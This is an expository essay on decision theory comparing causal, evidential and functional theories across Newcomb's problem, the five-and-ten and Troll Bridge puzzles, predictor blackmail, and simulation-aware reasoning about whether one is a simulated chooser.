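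Two outcomes are now impossible. You can't pay and have termites, and you can't refuse and have none. If you compare only the outcomes that remain, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so you pay. An evidential decision theorist does exactly this. But paying does nothing about termites. Let t be the probability that a house has them:

```
people who would pay:      (1 − t) × $1,000  +  t × $1,000,000
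people who would refuse:                        t × $1,000,000
```

If t is 1%, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. So crossing out impossible outcomes is not a sound method in general. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and refuse to pay. They distinguish this case from Newcomb's problem because the decision algorithm's output determines the contents of the box there, but here it determines only whether the letter arrives, not whether there are termites. The causal theorist replies that the output of this morning's run determined the contents of the box, and that she has no influence over that run.

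### Ensuring without causing

The philosopher John Leslie thinks it is a mistake to require influence. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines a deterministic universe whose two halves mirror each other. You meet your double at the boundary. If you throw a stone at a bird, your double throws one too. You don't cause his throw, and his own stone kills his bird, but you can still ensure that his bird dies by killing yours.

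Leslie calls this *quasi-causation*. Unlike causation, it runs both ways, since your double also quasi-causes your throw. It can also run backwards in time. Suppose a predictor has a computer model of you that runs faster than you do. When you take the $1,000, you quasi-cause the model to have taken its own $1,000 earlier. Seeing the model do this caused the predictor, in the ordinary sense, to leave the opaque box empty. Leslie concludes that Lewis is wrong to say that whether you get the million doesn't depend on what you do.

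To show where the dominance argument fails, Leslie replaces the computer model with an actor who watches you and tries to press whichever button you press. The actor sometimes makes mistakes, so all four outcomes are possible, and one button still pays more in each column of the table. But you would be foolish to reason from the table, because the actor usually copies you.

Leslie also thinks the copying can be quite poor and still give a player a reason to stay silent. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains a million minutes of freedom if the other stays silent, plus a thousand if he confesses. If the other player makes a different choice 49% of the time, staying silent is worth 510,000 minutes on average and confessing 491,000.

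The actor example shows that dominance arguments fail when the other player's move depends on yours. It doesn't settle the replica case, because you cause the actor's move but not the replica's, and that is the difference Lewis thinks matters. Leslie's best point is that people usually care about causation because it lets them bring about what they want, and in the mirrored universe they can reliably get a second dead bird without causing its death. The causal theorist has to say that this reliability gives no reason to act when it depends on a copy.

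### Whose hypotheticals are impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares object that the causal theorist's calculation requires her to imagine, absurdly, that her action changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They also point out that which action dominates depends on what one holds fixed: two-boxing if it is the prediction, and one-boxing if it is the rule that prediction and action match. So anyone who appeals to dominance has already assumed an answer to the question in dispute.

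Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee report for a philosophy journal, denies that causal theorists imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine a situation in which your decision function returns "one box". This answers the charge of impossibility but raises a problem in the case of perfect copies. The causal theorist leaves this morning's run as it was, so the two runs now differ. She imagines departing from the algorithm she shares with her copy, as a calculator might if a cosmic ray hit it. Such a departure is possible, but it is strange to consider one when the problem stipulates that it didn't happen.

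Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant of an old story, Death in Damascus, to argue that such hypotheticals lead to bad choices. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death goes to the city listed in his appointment book, which is always right about where the man will be. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to him.

Under causal decision theory, he should flee if he expects to stay and stay if he expects to flee. One proposal is that he should settle on the probabilities at which the two options look equally good, which are 50.05% for staying and 49.95% for fleeing. He treats Death's location as independent of his own, so staying looks worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000, or $499,500, and fleeing looks worth 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, also $499,500.

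Now somebody offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If he lets the coin decide, he really has a 50% chance of survival. But he calculates that tossing the coin is also worth $499,500, so he won't pay a dollar for it, even though he believes he will certainly die without it.

Schwarz replies that most causal theorists don't accept that their theory goes wrong in such cases. He was less sure about a case that grew out of a comment on his post. Three pilots reason from the same data and decide by majority vote whether to fly on or divert. They will agree unless cosmic rays have affected one of them, which is very unlikely, and only then would it be better to divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which would mean that cosmic rays have affected one of the pilots, so a causal theorist votes to divert. If all three reason this way, the plane diverts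 on every flight. Schwarz thought that intuitively they should vote to fly on. He called the result perplexing at first glance and noted that such a problem would be relatively easy to set up.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Timeless and functional decision theory avoid these results by having the agent consider what would happen if the algorithm itself returned something else. But if a deterministic algorithm returns "one box", the statement "it returns both boxes" is mathematically false.

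The standard account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, does not help here. On that account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours where A holds. A mathematical falsehood is true in no possible world, so every conditional that starts from one is trivially true.

Schwarz reaches the same result from how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. By that standard, if your algorithm returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

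He also sees a difficulty about probability. An agent who makes this supposition must stay certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate her payoffs. But elementary arithmetic implies that her algorithm returns "one box". Under the supposition she is therefore certain of some statements but not of what they imply, which breaks the laws of probability. This affects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that their theory satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler constraints on preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

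It is also unclear what else would change if an algorithm's output were different. If 678 × 987 were 669,168 instead of 669,186, would 679 × 987 also be smaller by 18? Similarly, if your algorithm took both boxes here, would it also take both when the transparent box holds $999 instead of $1,000? Schwarz points out that if it would, the theory may recommend an act because acting similarly in some other problem is beneficial.

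Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They call the lack of a satisfactory account "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Their formula would need an operation that updates an agent's beliefs as if a given mathematical sentence were true. They don't know how to define one, so they assume the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of her algorithm. They say the largest open problem for their theory may be how to construct such a graph from observation.

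Yudkowsky and Soares still regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps only while nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. Yudkowsky and Soares also want their agent to reason from such suppositions when she is almost certain of her own output, and in that case they rely entirely on the graph.

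Schwarz asks why they don't use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". This is true of some agents and false of others, so supposing it involves no impossibility. It works well when the predictor scanned you, since he would have found something different if you had been a different kind of agent. It works less well for two copies with no common history, like calculators that humans and aliens built independently. If you had been a different kind of agent, your distant copy would have stayed the same. To preserve the match, you have to suppose that the copy would have changed too, and then you again need a rule for what changes with you.

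### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could try to avoid suppositions altogether and act only on what she can prove. In logic, "if I take this, I get that" is true whenever I don't take it, so a false "if" causes no contradiction. But it causes another trouble, which has nothing to do with predictors. An agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and she runs this program:

```
agent():
    if Peano arithmetic proves, for some x greater than y,
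       "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y":
        take the five
    otherwise take the ten
```

This looks safe because she takes the smaller note only if she has proved that it pays more. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent takes the five, since 5 is greater than 0.
2. She gets $5, so the first half of P is true. She doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well.
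3. So if P is provable, P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this from the text of her program.
4. By Löb's theorem, which also made two FairBots cooperate, P is provable.

So she takes the five. She has made no logical error, and P is true, but only because she acts on it. She learns nothing from P about what she would have received by taking the ten.

One repair is to have her first check whether Peano arithmetic proves that she won't take a particular note, and take that note if it does. Since taking the ten obviously pays $10, a proof of P would yield a proof that she doesn't take the ten. She would then take it, and Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof, and she takes the ten.

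No real program can check every proof. The agent can stop her search at a maximum length, provided that she allows slightly longer proofs about her own choice than about payoffs. Otherwise she may find P without finding the consequence that should have stopped her.

The rule can also fail when she searches every proof. In a simplified version of the Troll Bridge puzzle, crossing a bridge is worth $10 and staying is worth nothing, but the bridge collapses under her if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. She crosses if there is a proof that she won't. Failing that, she stays if there is a proof of "if I cross, the bridge collapses", and otherwise crosses.

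Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the bridge collapses if she crosses. Then it also proves that she won't cross. If she crosses anyway, it can prove that too, so it is inconsistent and the bridge does collapse. Hence if "if I cross, the bridge collapses" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so she doesn't cross, even though the bridge is sound. She would cross if she used stronger axioms that imply the consistency of Peano arithmetic, but the same problem arises with another bridge that depends on the consistency of those axioms.

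Another fix is to look for the best payoffs first, as Slepnev's agent did. She looks for a proof that some option pays $10, finds one for taking the ten, and takes it before considering anything worse. Any proof she acts on is then correct about the option she takes, as long as her axioms prove only truths. But she needs a list of possible payoffs and a rule for when to give up on one and try the next. In Drescher's problem, this agent still computes that the box is empty and takes both boxes.

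She might also leave some room for chance, so that every option has a probability above zero and she can learn what usually follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a counterexample, aimed at evidential decision theory. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she decided, and she then needs a hospital check that costs $1,000. If she believes that she nearly always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, and it looks worth −$900. So she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. If she instead believes that she nearly always takes the $100, then taking the $1 looks worth −$999, so she takes the $100 and confirms that belief too.

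An intervention solves all of these cases. The agent sets her output to "take the ten" and finds that she has $10. Both causal and functional decision theorists take the larger sum this way. But an intervention requires a graph, and the functional theorist's graph must also show which other things in the world depend on her algorithm. The proof-searching agents were an attempt to discover those dependencies without a graph.

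### Blackmail and borrowed money

Schwarz would reject functional decision theory even if somebody supplied the missing account, because he finds its recommendations insane. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and nobody else will ever learn what you did. Schwarz says you should obviously pay. The theory may imply that you should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict people's choices seldom threaten those who would refuse. He answers that someone is already blackmailing you, so avoiding blackmail isn't an option.

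The theory doesn't always recommend refusing to pay. Suppose the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and, by mistake, a fraction e of those who wouldn't. People who would pay always lose the sum demanded, while those who would refuse lose e times the damage on average. If the damage is $1,000,000, refusing is better when e is below 0.1% for a demand of $1,000, or below one in a million for a demand of $1. When a commenter accused Schwarz of missing this, he replied that the theory still tells you not to pay the $1 in a possible case where the blackmailer is highly reliable but not perfect. He is right, because if e is one in ten million, an agent who follows the theory and receives the threat gives up $1,000,000 to save $1.

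Another exchange in the comments produced a more everyday example. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't foreseen that functional decision theory would lead him to return the $9. Fred compares keeping $11 with keeping $10, and hands over the $9. The commenter asked whether Fred should hallucinate $11 in his pocket when he has $20. A functional decision theorist can reply that this is the hitchhiker's problem with smaller sums, and that people who return the money end up with $1 more. Schwarz objects that this $1 depends on what happened on Monday, while Fred is choosing on Friday.

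The two sides measure success differently. Among agents who already face the same threat, those who pay do better, but those who refuse can do better if one also counts how often agents face threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might care about the second measure, but he would build a causal agent with different desires. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, two clones get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. An agent who cares equally about both sentences would consider the total. If the other clone stays silent, the total is 2 years for staying silent and 10 for confessing. If the other confesses, it is 10 either way, so silence is never worse.

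A commenter objected that this blurs the line between what an agent wants and how she pursues it. The change also doesn't help selfish copies, who are the subject of the original problem. Schwarz's engineered agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doesn't mind because he thinks such situations almost never arise.

### A regress of fathers

Schwarz's other counterexample, Procreation, also contains a regress. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. So it recommends having them, and he is miserable. A causal decision theorist with the same father would have no children and would live a better life.

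One commenter argued that this story contradicts itself. If the father faced the same choice, his existence depended on the grandfather's decision, and so on back to a first man whose existence didn't depend on such a decision. That man would have no children, so the line would end with him. But this assumes that the first man knows he is first. He is in the same position as the innermost chooser in a finite chain of boxes. If he can't tell, he has the same information as his descendants and makes the same decision, so the line continues.

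Schwarz also assumes less than the commenter supposed. He stipulated only that the man has *reason to believe* his father faced the same choice, so the story can be consistent even if that belief is false.

Another commenter called the comparison unfair because the two men face different payoffs. The functional theorist's alternative to misery is never having lived, while the causal theorist's is a good life. The same defense was made for timeless agents against the predictor who had simulated one of them, and it has the same weakness. The alternatives differ only if the son's decision and his father's must be the same, and a causal theorist will say that the father made his decision long ago.

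## Not knowing whether one is the simulation

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because she is sure that nothing she does now can affect what is in the opaque one. If the predictor works by simulating her, she should be less sure, because the simulation hears the same announcement and has the same thoughts. She may be the simulation, in which case the predictor hasn't acted on her decision yet. Aaronson takes one box, and this possibility is the only justification for doing so that makes sense to him. He writes that if you are the simulation, your decision affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

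### A causal reason to take one box

The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* works out this idea. One reader objected that a causal theorist can't accept a choice that affects an earlier prediction. The author replied by listing the events in order:

1. The predictor scans the real chooser and simulates her.
2. The simulated chooser decides.
3. The predictor fills the real box or leaves it empty, depending on that decision.
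4. The real chooser decides.

Every influence runs forwards in time. The simulated decision affects the real box, the real decision affects only what the real chooser takes, and neither decision affects the other. The chooser doesn't know whether she is at step 2 or step 4. A commenter compared this to the ordinary predicament of having to act without knowing whether someone else has already made a decision that the action could influence.

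Suppose she cares only about the real person's money. Let s be her credence, or degree of confidence, that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing gains the real person $1,000,000. If she isn't, it costs the real person $1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends one box when

```
s × 1,000,000  >  (1 − s) × 1,000
```

which simplifies to s > 1/1001, or about 0.1%. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing gains $499,500 on average.

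Neal does the same calculation for an evidential theorist and gets $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this is twice the causal theorist's figure, because the evidential theorist also counts the evidence that the other chooser has probably taken one box, while the causal theorist counts only the effects of her own choice. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that a causal agent who may be a simulation influences either her own winnings or the prediction, but never both. A timeless agent chooses as if she determined both at once. The causal argument therefore doesn't need two identical algorithms. The simulation can make mistakes, as long as the chooser can't tell whether she is the simulation.

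The same reasoning leads a causal agent to pay in counterfactual mugging, a problem for which timeless decision theory had no answer. The predictor asks for $1,000 if a coin lands heads, and if it lands tails he gives $1,000,000 to anyone he predicts would have paid. To make that prediction, he has to simulate someone who is told that the coin landed heads. If he runs the simulation only after tails, a person who hears "heads" is equally likely to be the real chooser after heads or the simulated one after tails. Paying then gains $499,500 on average, which equals the expected value, before the toss, of a policy of paying.

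### How large the credence should be

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. He tosses a coin, then fills the box at random if it lands heads and simulates the chooser if it lands tails. Philosophers disagree about what credence, s, she should have that she is the simulation. "Halfers" think heads and tails are still equally likely, and split the credence in tails equally between the real and the simulated chooser, so s is 1/4. "Thirders" count three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails), so s is 1/3. The same dispute arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't remember any earlier waking.

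Both answers are far above 1/1001, so she takes one box either way. The dispute matters only for very weak predictors. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, his accuracy is (1 + t)/2.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Takes one box if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | t/2 | about 0.501 |
| Thirder | t/(1 + t) | 0.5005 |

The thirder's threshold is the same one that evidential decision theory gives. More generally, Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with a thirder's credences can always settle on the policy with the highest expected payoff in advance without wanting to deviate from it. The proof assumes that other agents' behaviour varies smoothly with hers and that they randomise independently each time they act.

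### Predictors who use statistics

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser might identify with the prediction even if the predictor hasn't simulated anyone, because anything that reliably does what she does may count as a copy of her. Neal disagrees. He takes one box only if the predictor simulates his thoughts, and takes both if it relies on statistics about groups of people.

He argues for this with a simpler problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone in a town. If most of the townspeople would take one box, the predictor fills every opaque box, and otherwise it fills none. You know that 80% of them would choose the same way, but not which way. If you consider yourself typical and start with no opinion, taking one box raises your confidence that the boxes are full from 50% to 80%. An evidential theorist therefore gives one-boxing an expected value of $800,000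 and two-boxing $201,000. But your choice is only evidence of whether the boxes are full and doesn't affect it, and in any such town everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than everyone who takes one.

A more accurate statistical predictor divides people into many groups but still treats everyone in a group alike. Within each group, two-boxers therefore average $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers are richer overall only because more of them belong to groups for which the predictor usually fills the box.

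Neal supports his verdict with a story from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the predictor relies on a single gene. If you took a test to find out which variant you have, you would then take both boxes whatever the result, so Neal thinks you should take both even without the test. The philosopher Arif Ahmed replies that your choice is evidence of what is in the box before you see the result but not afterwards, so you can reasonably choose differently in the two situations. But if the predictor is 90% accurate and the two variants are equally common, an evidential theorist would then refuse even a free test, because she expects $900,000 from one-boxing untested and only $501,000 from learning her variant and taking both boxes. A causal theorist will find it strange to avoid free information about a box whose contents are already fixed.

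Neal thinks statistical predictors also pose a problem for functional decision theory. If it recommends two-boxing because nobody has modelled the chooser, its followers end up as poor as causal theorists, and Yudkowsky and Soares lose one of their main arguments for it. If it recommends one-boxing, the chooser has to imagine that the people in the predictor's records also chose differently, which Neal calls a rather extravagant hypothetical. He considers the theory superfluous when the predictor simulates the chooser, because causal decision theory already recommends one-boxing in that case.

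### Several unreliable simulations

Neal doubts that one simulation of a person would always match her, so he considers a predictor who runs three and goes with the majority. Suppose that the real chooser and all three simulated ones take one box with the same probability p, each using her own random numbers. Two or three of the simulated choosers take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real chooser's expected payoff is

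```
1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³)  +  1,000 × (1 − p)
```

Her expected payoff is highest when p(1 − p) = 1/6000, which makes p about 0.99983. It is then about eight cents more than the $1,000,000 she would get by always taking one box. Occasionally taking both boxes helps because the real chooser collects an extra $1,000 when she does so, and if a simulated chooser does so, the other two almost always outvote her.

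The chooser can arrive at the same p from her own point of view. The probability that she is real is 1/4. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, one-boxing therefore gains her

```
3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000  −  1/4 × 1,000
```

At p = 0.99983 this is zero, so she has no reason to prefer either option and is content to leave the choice to chance.

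Neal argues that the eight cents refute the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must make one choice. He is right, but the argument from identical algorithms does not depend on that idea. Copies with separate random numbers can share a probability and still act differently, like the players in Hofstadter's telegram game. A timeless agent looking for the best shared probability would also arrive at 0.99983.

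If p is zero, the first term of the formula disappears, because a single simulated chooser can't change the majority. Taking one box then loses $250 on average, so a causal agent who expects her copies to take both boxes will take both herself. If all four reason this way, their expectations are correct, and the real one leaves with $1,000. A timeless agent avoids this outcome because she compares what would happen if all four changed together, so her theory is still useful when the predictor runs several simulations.

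The theorem of Cooper and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees only that the best policy is one of those a causal agent can settle on. In their example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88. A causal agent can also settle on always defecting, or on cooperating with probability 0.36, which has the lowest expected payoff of all.

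In another problem with several self-supporting choices, Neal picks the stable one with the highest expected payoff. A causal agent who followed this rule here would almost always take one box. But to apply it, she has to compare the expected payoff of each policy if all her copies adopt it, which is close to how a timeless agent reasons.

### Whether the choosers must reason alike

*Newcomb's Paradox*, on the website of the physics research programme Constructor Theory, combines uncertainty about being the simulation with a requirement that both choosers reason identically. The chooser is an automaton whose goal is to get as many puppies as possible. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor foresaw the automaton opening only A, and one if he foresaw it opening both. An automaton that opens only A therefore gets three puppies, and one that opens both gets two.

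The predictor has simulated the automaton perfectly, so the real and simulated automata must have the same algorithm and the same inputs. Neither can know which one it is, because then their information would differ. The simulated automaton must consider that the boxes may still be empty and that the predictor may fill them based on the automaton's choice. It therefore opens only A, and so does the real automaton, which reasons the same way.

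Requiring both automata to reason identically doesn't lead to this result by itself. One could equally start with the real automaton, argue that it should open both boxes because they are already full, and conclude that the simulation must do the same. To choose between these arguments, the automaton can weigh the chance s that it is the simulation, as a causal theorist would. Opening only A gains two puppies if it is the simulation and loses one if it is real, so it should open only A if s is above 1/3. Or it can compare only the outcomes in which both automata choose alike, which are three puppies if they open only A and two if they open both boxes. In that case s doesn't matter.

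The two methods agree when s is 1/2, which is the natural credence for an automaton with one perfect copy. They disagree if the automaton is, say, 70% confident that it is real. Using the causal calculation, it and its copy then both open both boxes, so the real automaton gets two puppies instead of three.

### Credence over nested levels

If the predictor nests his simulations, only the chooser at level 1 determines what is in the real box. A causal agent who wants money only for the real person can therefore ignore every level except 0 and 1. Suppose that nothing tells her which level she is at, and that her credences in these two levels are s₀ and s₁. She takes one box when

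```
s₁ × 1,000,000  >  s₀ × 1,000
```

With n nested simulations and equal credence in all n + 1 levels, one-boxing gains the agent $999,000/(n + 1) on average. This is $499,500 for one simulation, $99,900 for nine and $999 for 999. The gain shrinks because she is less likely to be at level 0 or level 1, the only levels where her choice affects the payoff. But the possible gain at level 1 is always 1,000 times the possible loss at level 0, so she takes one box however long the chain is, provided it is finite.

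In an endless chain, she can't have equal credence in every level, because the total would be either zero or infinite instead of 1. The thirder's rule doesn't help, because it divides the expected number of choosers in a given position by the expected number of choosers altogether, which is infinite here. She could use unequal credences, such as 1/2 for level 0, 1/4 for level 1, 1/8 for level 2 and so on, and one-boxing would then gain $249,500. But nothing in the problem favours these credences over others, including some that would lead her to take both boxes. The argument from identical algorithms avoids this difficulty because it compares the levels' choices directly, without using credences.

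A predictor who stops at random with probability ε avoids the difficulty. The simulated chooser at level k exists with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected number of choosers, including the real one, is 1/ε. A thirder's credence in level k is then ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. Her credence in level 1 is 1 − ε times her credence in level 0, so she takes one box when 1 − ε is above 0.001, or equivalently when ε is below 0.999. One-boxing has the higher expected value under the same condition.

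### Whether a simulation has a point of view

A chooser can wonder whether she is the simulation only if simulations can be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system's processes do and not on what it is made of. On this view, an accurate simulation of someone's thoughts is conscious. Others believe that such a simulation would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. If they are right, a chooser knows from her own experience that she is not the simulation. Neal thinks she should then treat the predictor like one who uses statistics, and take both boxes.

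To have no causal reason to take one box, she would have to be extremely confident that the simulation is not conscious. Let c be her credence that it is conscious. By the thirder's rule, her credence that she is the simulation is c/(1 + c), which is above 1/1001 whenever c is above 0.001. Someone who is 99% sure that simulations are not conscious therefore still has a causal reason to take one box.

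Relying on zombies is also somewhat self-defeating. If the simulation is accurate, it goes through the same steps, concludes that it is conscious and therefore real, and takes both boxes. The predictor then leaves the real box empty, so the real chooser leaves with $1,000, even though she may be right that she isn't the simulation. A timeless agent doesn't have to settle the question, because a computation has the same output whether or not anyone experiences it. Neal allows that functional decision theory might do better than causal decision theory if a simulation can be too accurate to count as a statistical prediction but not accurate enough to be conscious.

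A simulation might also be too good to count as a separate conscious being. Neal raises this doubt about a perfect simulation in identical surroundings, and about an artificial intelligence that runs on two computers with the same inputs, which might be two minds or one. If there is only one mind, "Am I the real one?" has no answer, so the causal calculation has no value for s. But Neal points out that the prediction then doesn't come before the choice, at least in some sense, so the causal argument for taking both boxes is also in doubt.

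### Whether a simulation wants the real person's money

The condition s > 1/1001 assumes that a simulated chooser wants the real person to be rich. When a reader raised a related point in 2005, Aaronson answered that this was the chooser's goal "by assumption". *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption but admits that the theory may fail on this point.

Only a little concern is necessary. Suppose that, as a simulation, she values a dollar for the real person w times as much as she would value a dollar for herself if she were real. She should then take one box when

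```
s × w × 1,000,000  >  (1 − s) × 1,000
```

If s is 1/2, w only has to be above 0.001. If w is zero, nothing she does as a simulation matters to her, so she should decide as if she were real. Causal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends taking only one.

Neal finds it bizarre that a simulated person would care nothing for the real one, since the two have almost the same thoughts and the simulated person can never be sure she isn't real. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future self. An egoist can answer that her future self will remember what she is doing now, while the real person will remember nothing of the simulation. This answer may show that the indifference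 is coherent, but not that it is likely.

Selfish copies cause more trouble in a case from the forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory*. You sit at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If the original person presses "sim", the computer creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, who face what looks like the same choice, although their buttons create nobody. Everyone cares only about her own payoff:

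| | Presses "sim" | Presses "not sim" |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each copy | 0.2 | 0.1 |

You get 0.1 more by pressing "sim" whether you are the original or a copy, so a causal agent presses it whatever her credences are. But if you press it, you are one of 1,001 people who all pressed it, and their average payoff is (1 + 1,000 × 0.2)/1,001, or about 0.20. If you press "not sim", there are no copies, so you are the original and get 0.9.

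One commenter suspected a regress, in which your chance of being a copy depends on which button you press, which depends on your calculation, which depends on your chance of being a copy. Another replied that you can consider each button separately, work out your chance of being a copy if you press it, and compare the results. A timeless agent likewise considers each possible output instead of predicting her own.

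The comparison of 0.20 with 0.9 is less clearly a reason to press "not sim". A commenter likened pressing it for that reason to destroying the evidence for global warming, which would make people expect a catastrophe less without making one less likely. The original gets 0.9 if she presses "not sim", but if she had pressed "sim" she would have been the same person and got 1. This reply assumes that a person's survival depends on physical continuity, so that pressing a button can't turn her into one of the copies. The same commenter thought that if survival consists only in psychological continuity, each copy has as good a claim as the original to be her future self, and she should press "not sim".

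The recommendation also depends on each agent caring about her own payoff. "Sim" is better by 1 to 0.9 if everyone wants the original to do well, and by 201 to 0.9 if everyone wants the highest total. "Not sim" is better only if each agent averages her own payoff over all the people she might be. A timeless agent who chooses for all her copies still has to decide which of these quantities to maximise. In Newcomb's problem, a shared concern for the real person's money settles this, and both the timeless agent and the causal agent who may be a simulation take one box.
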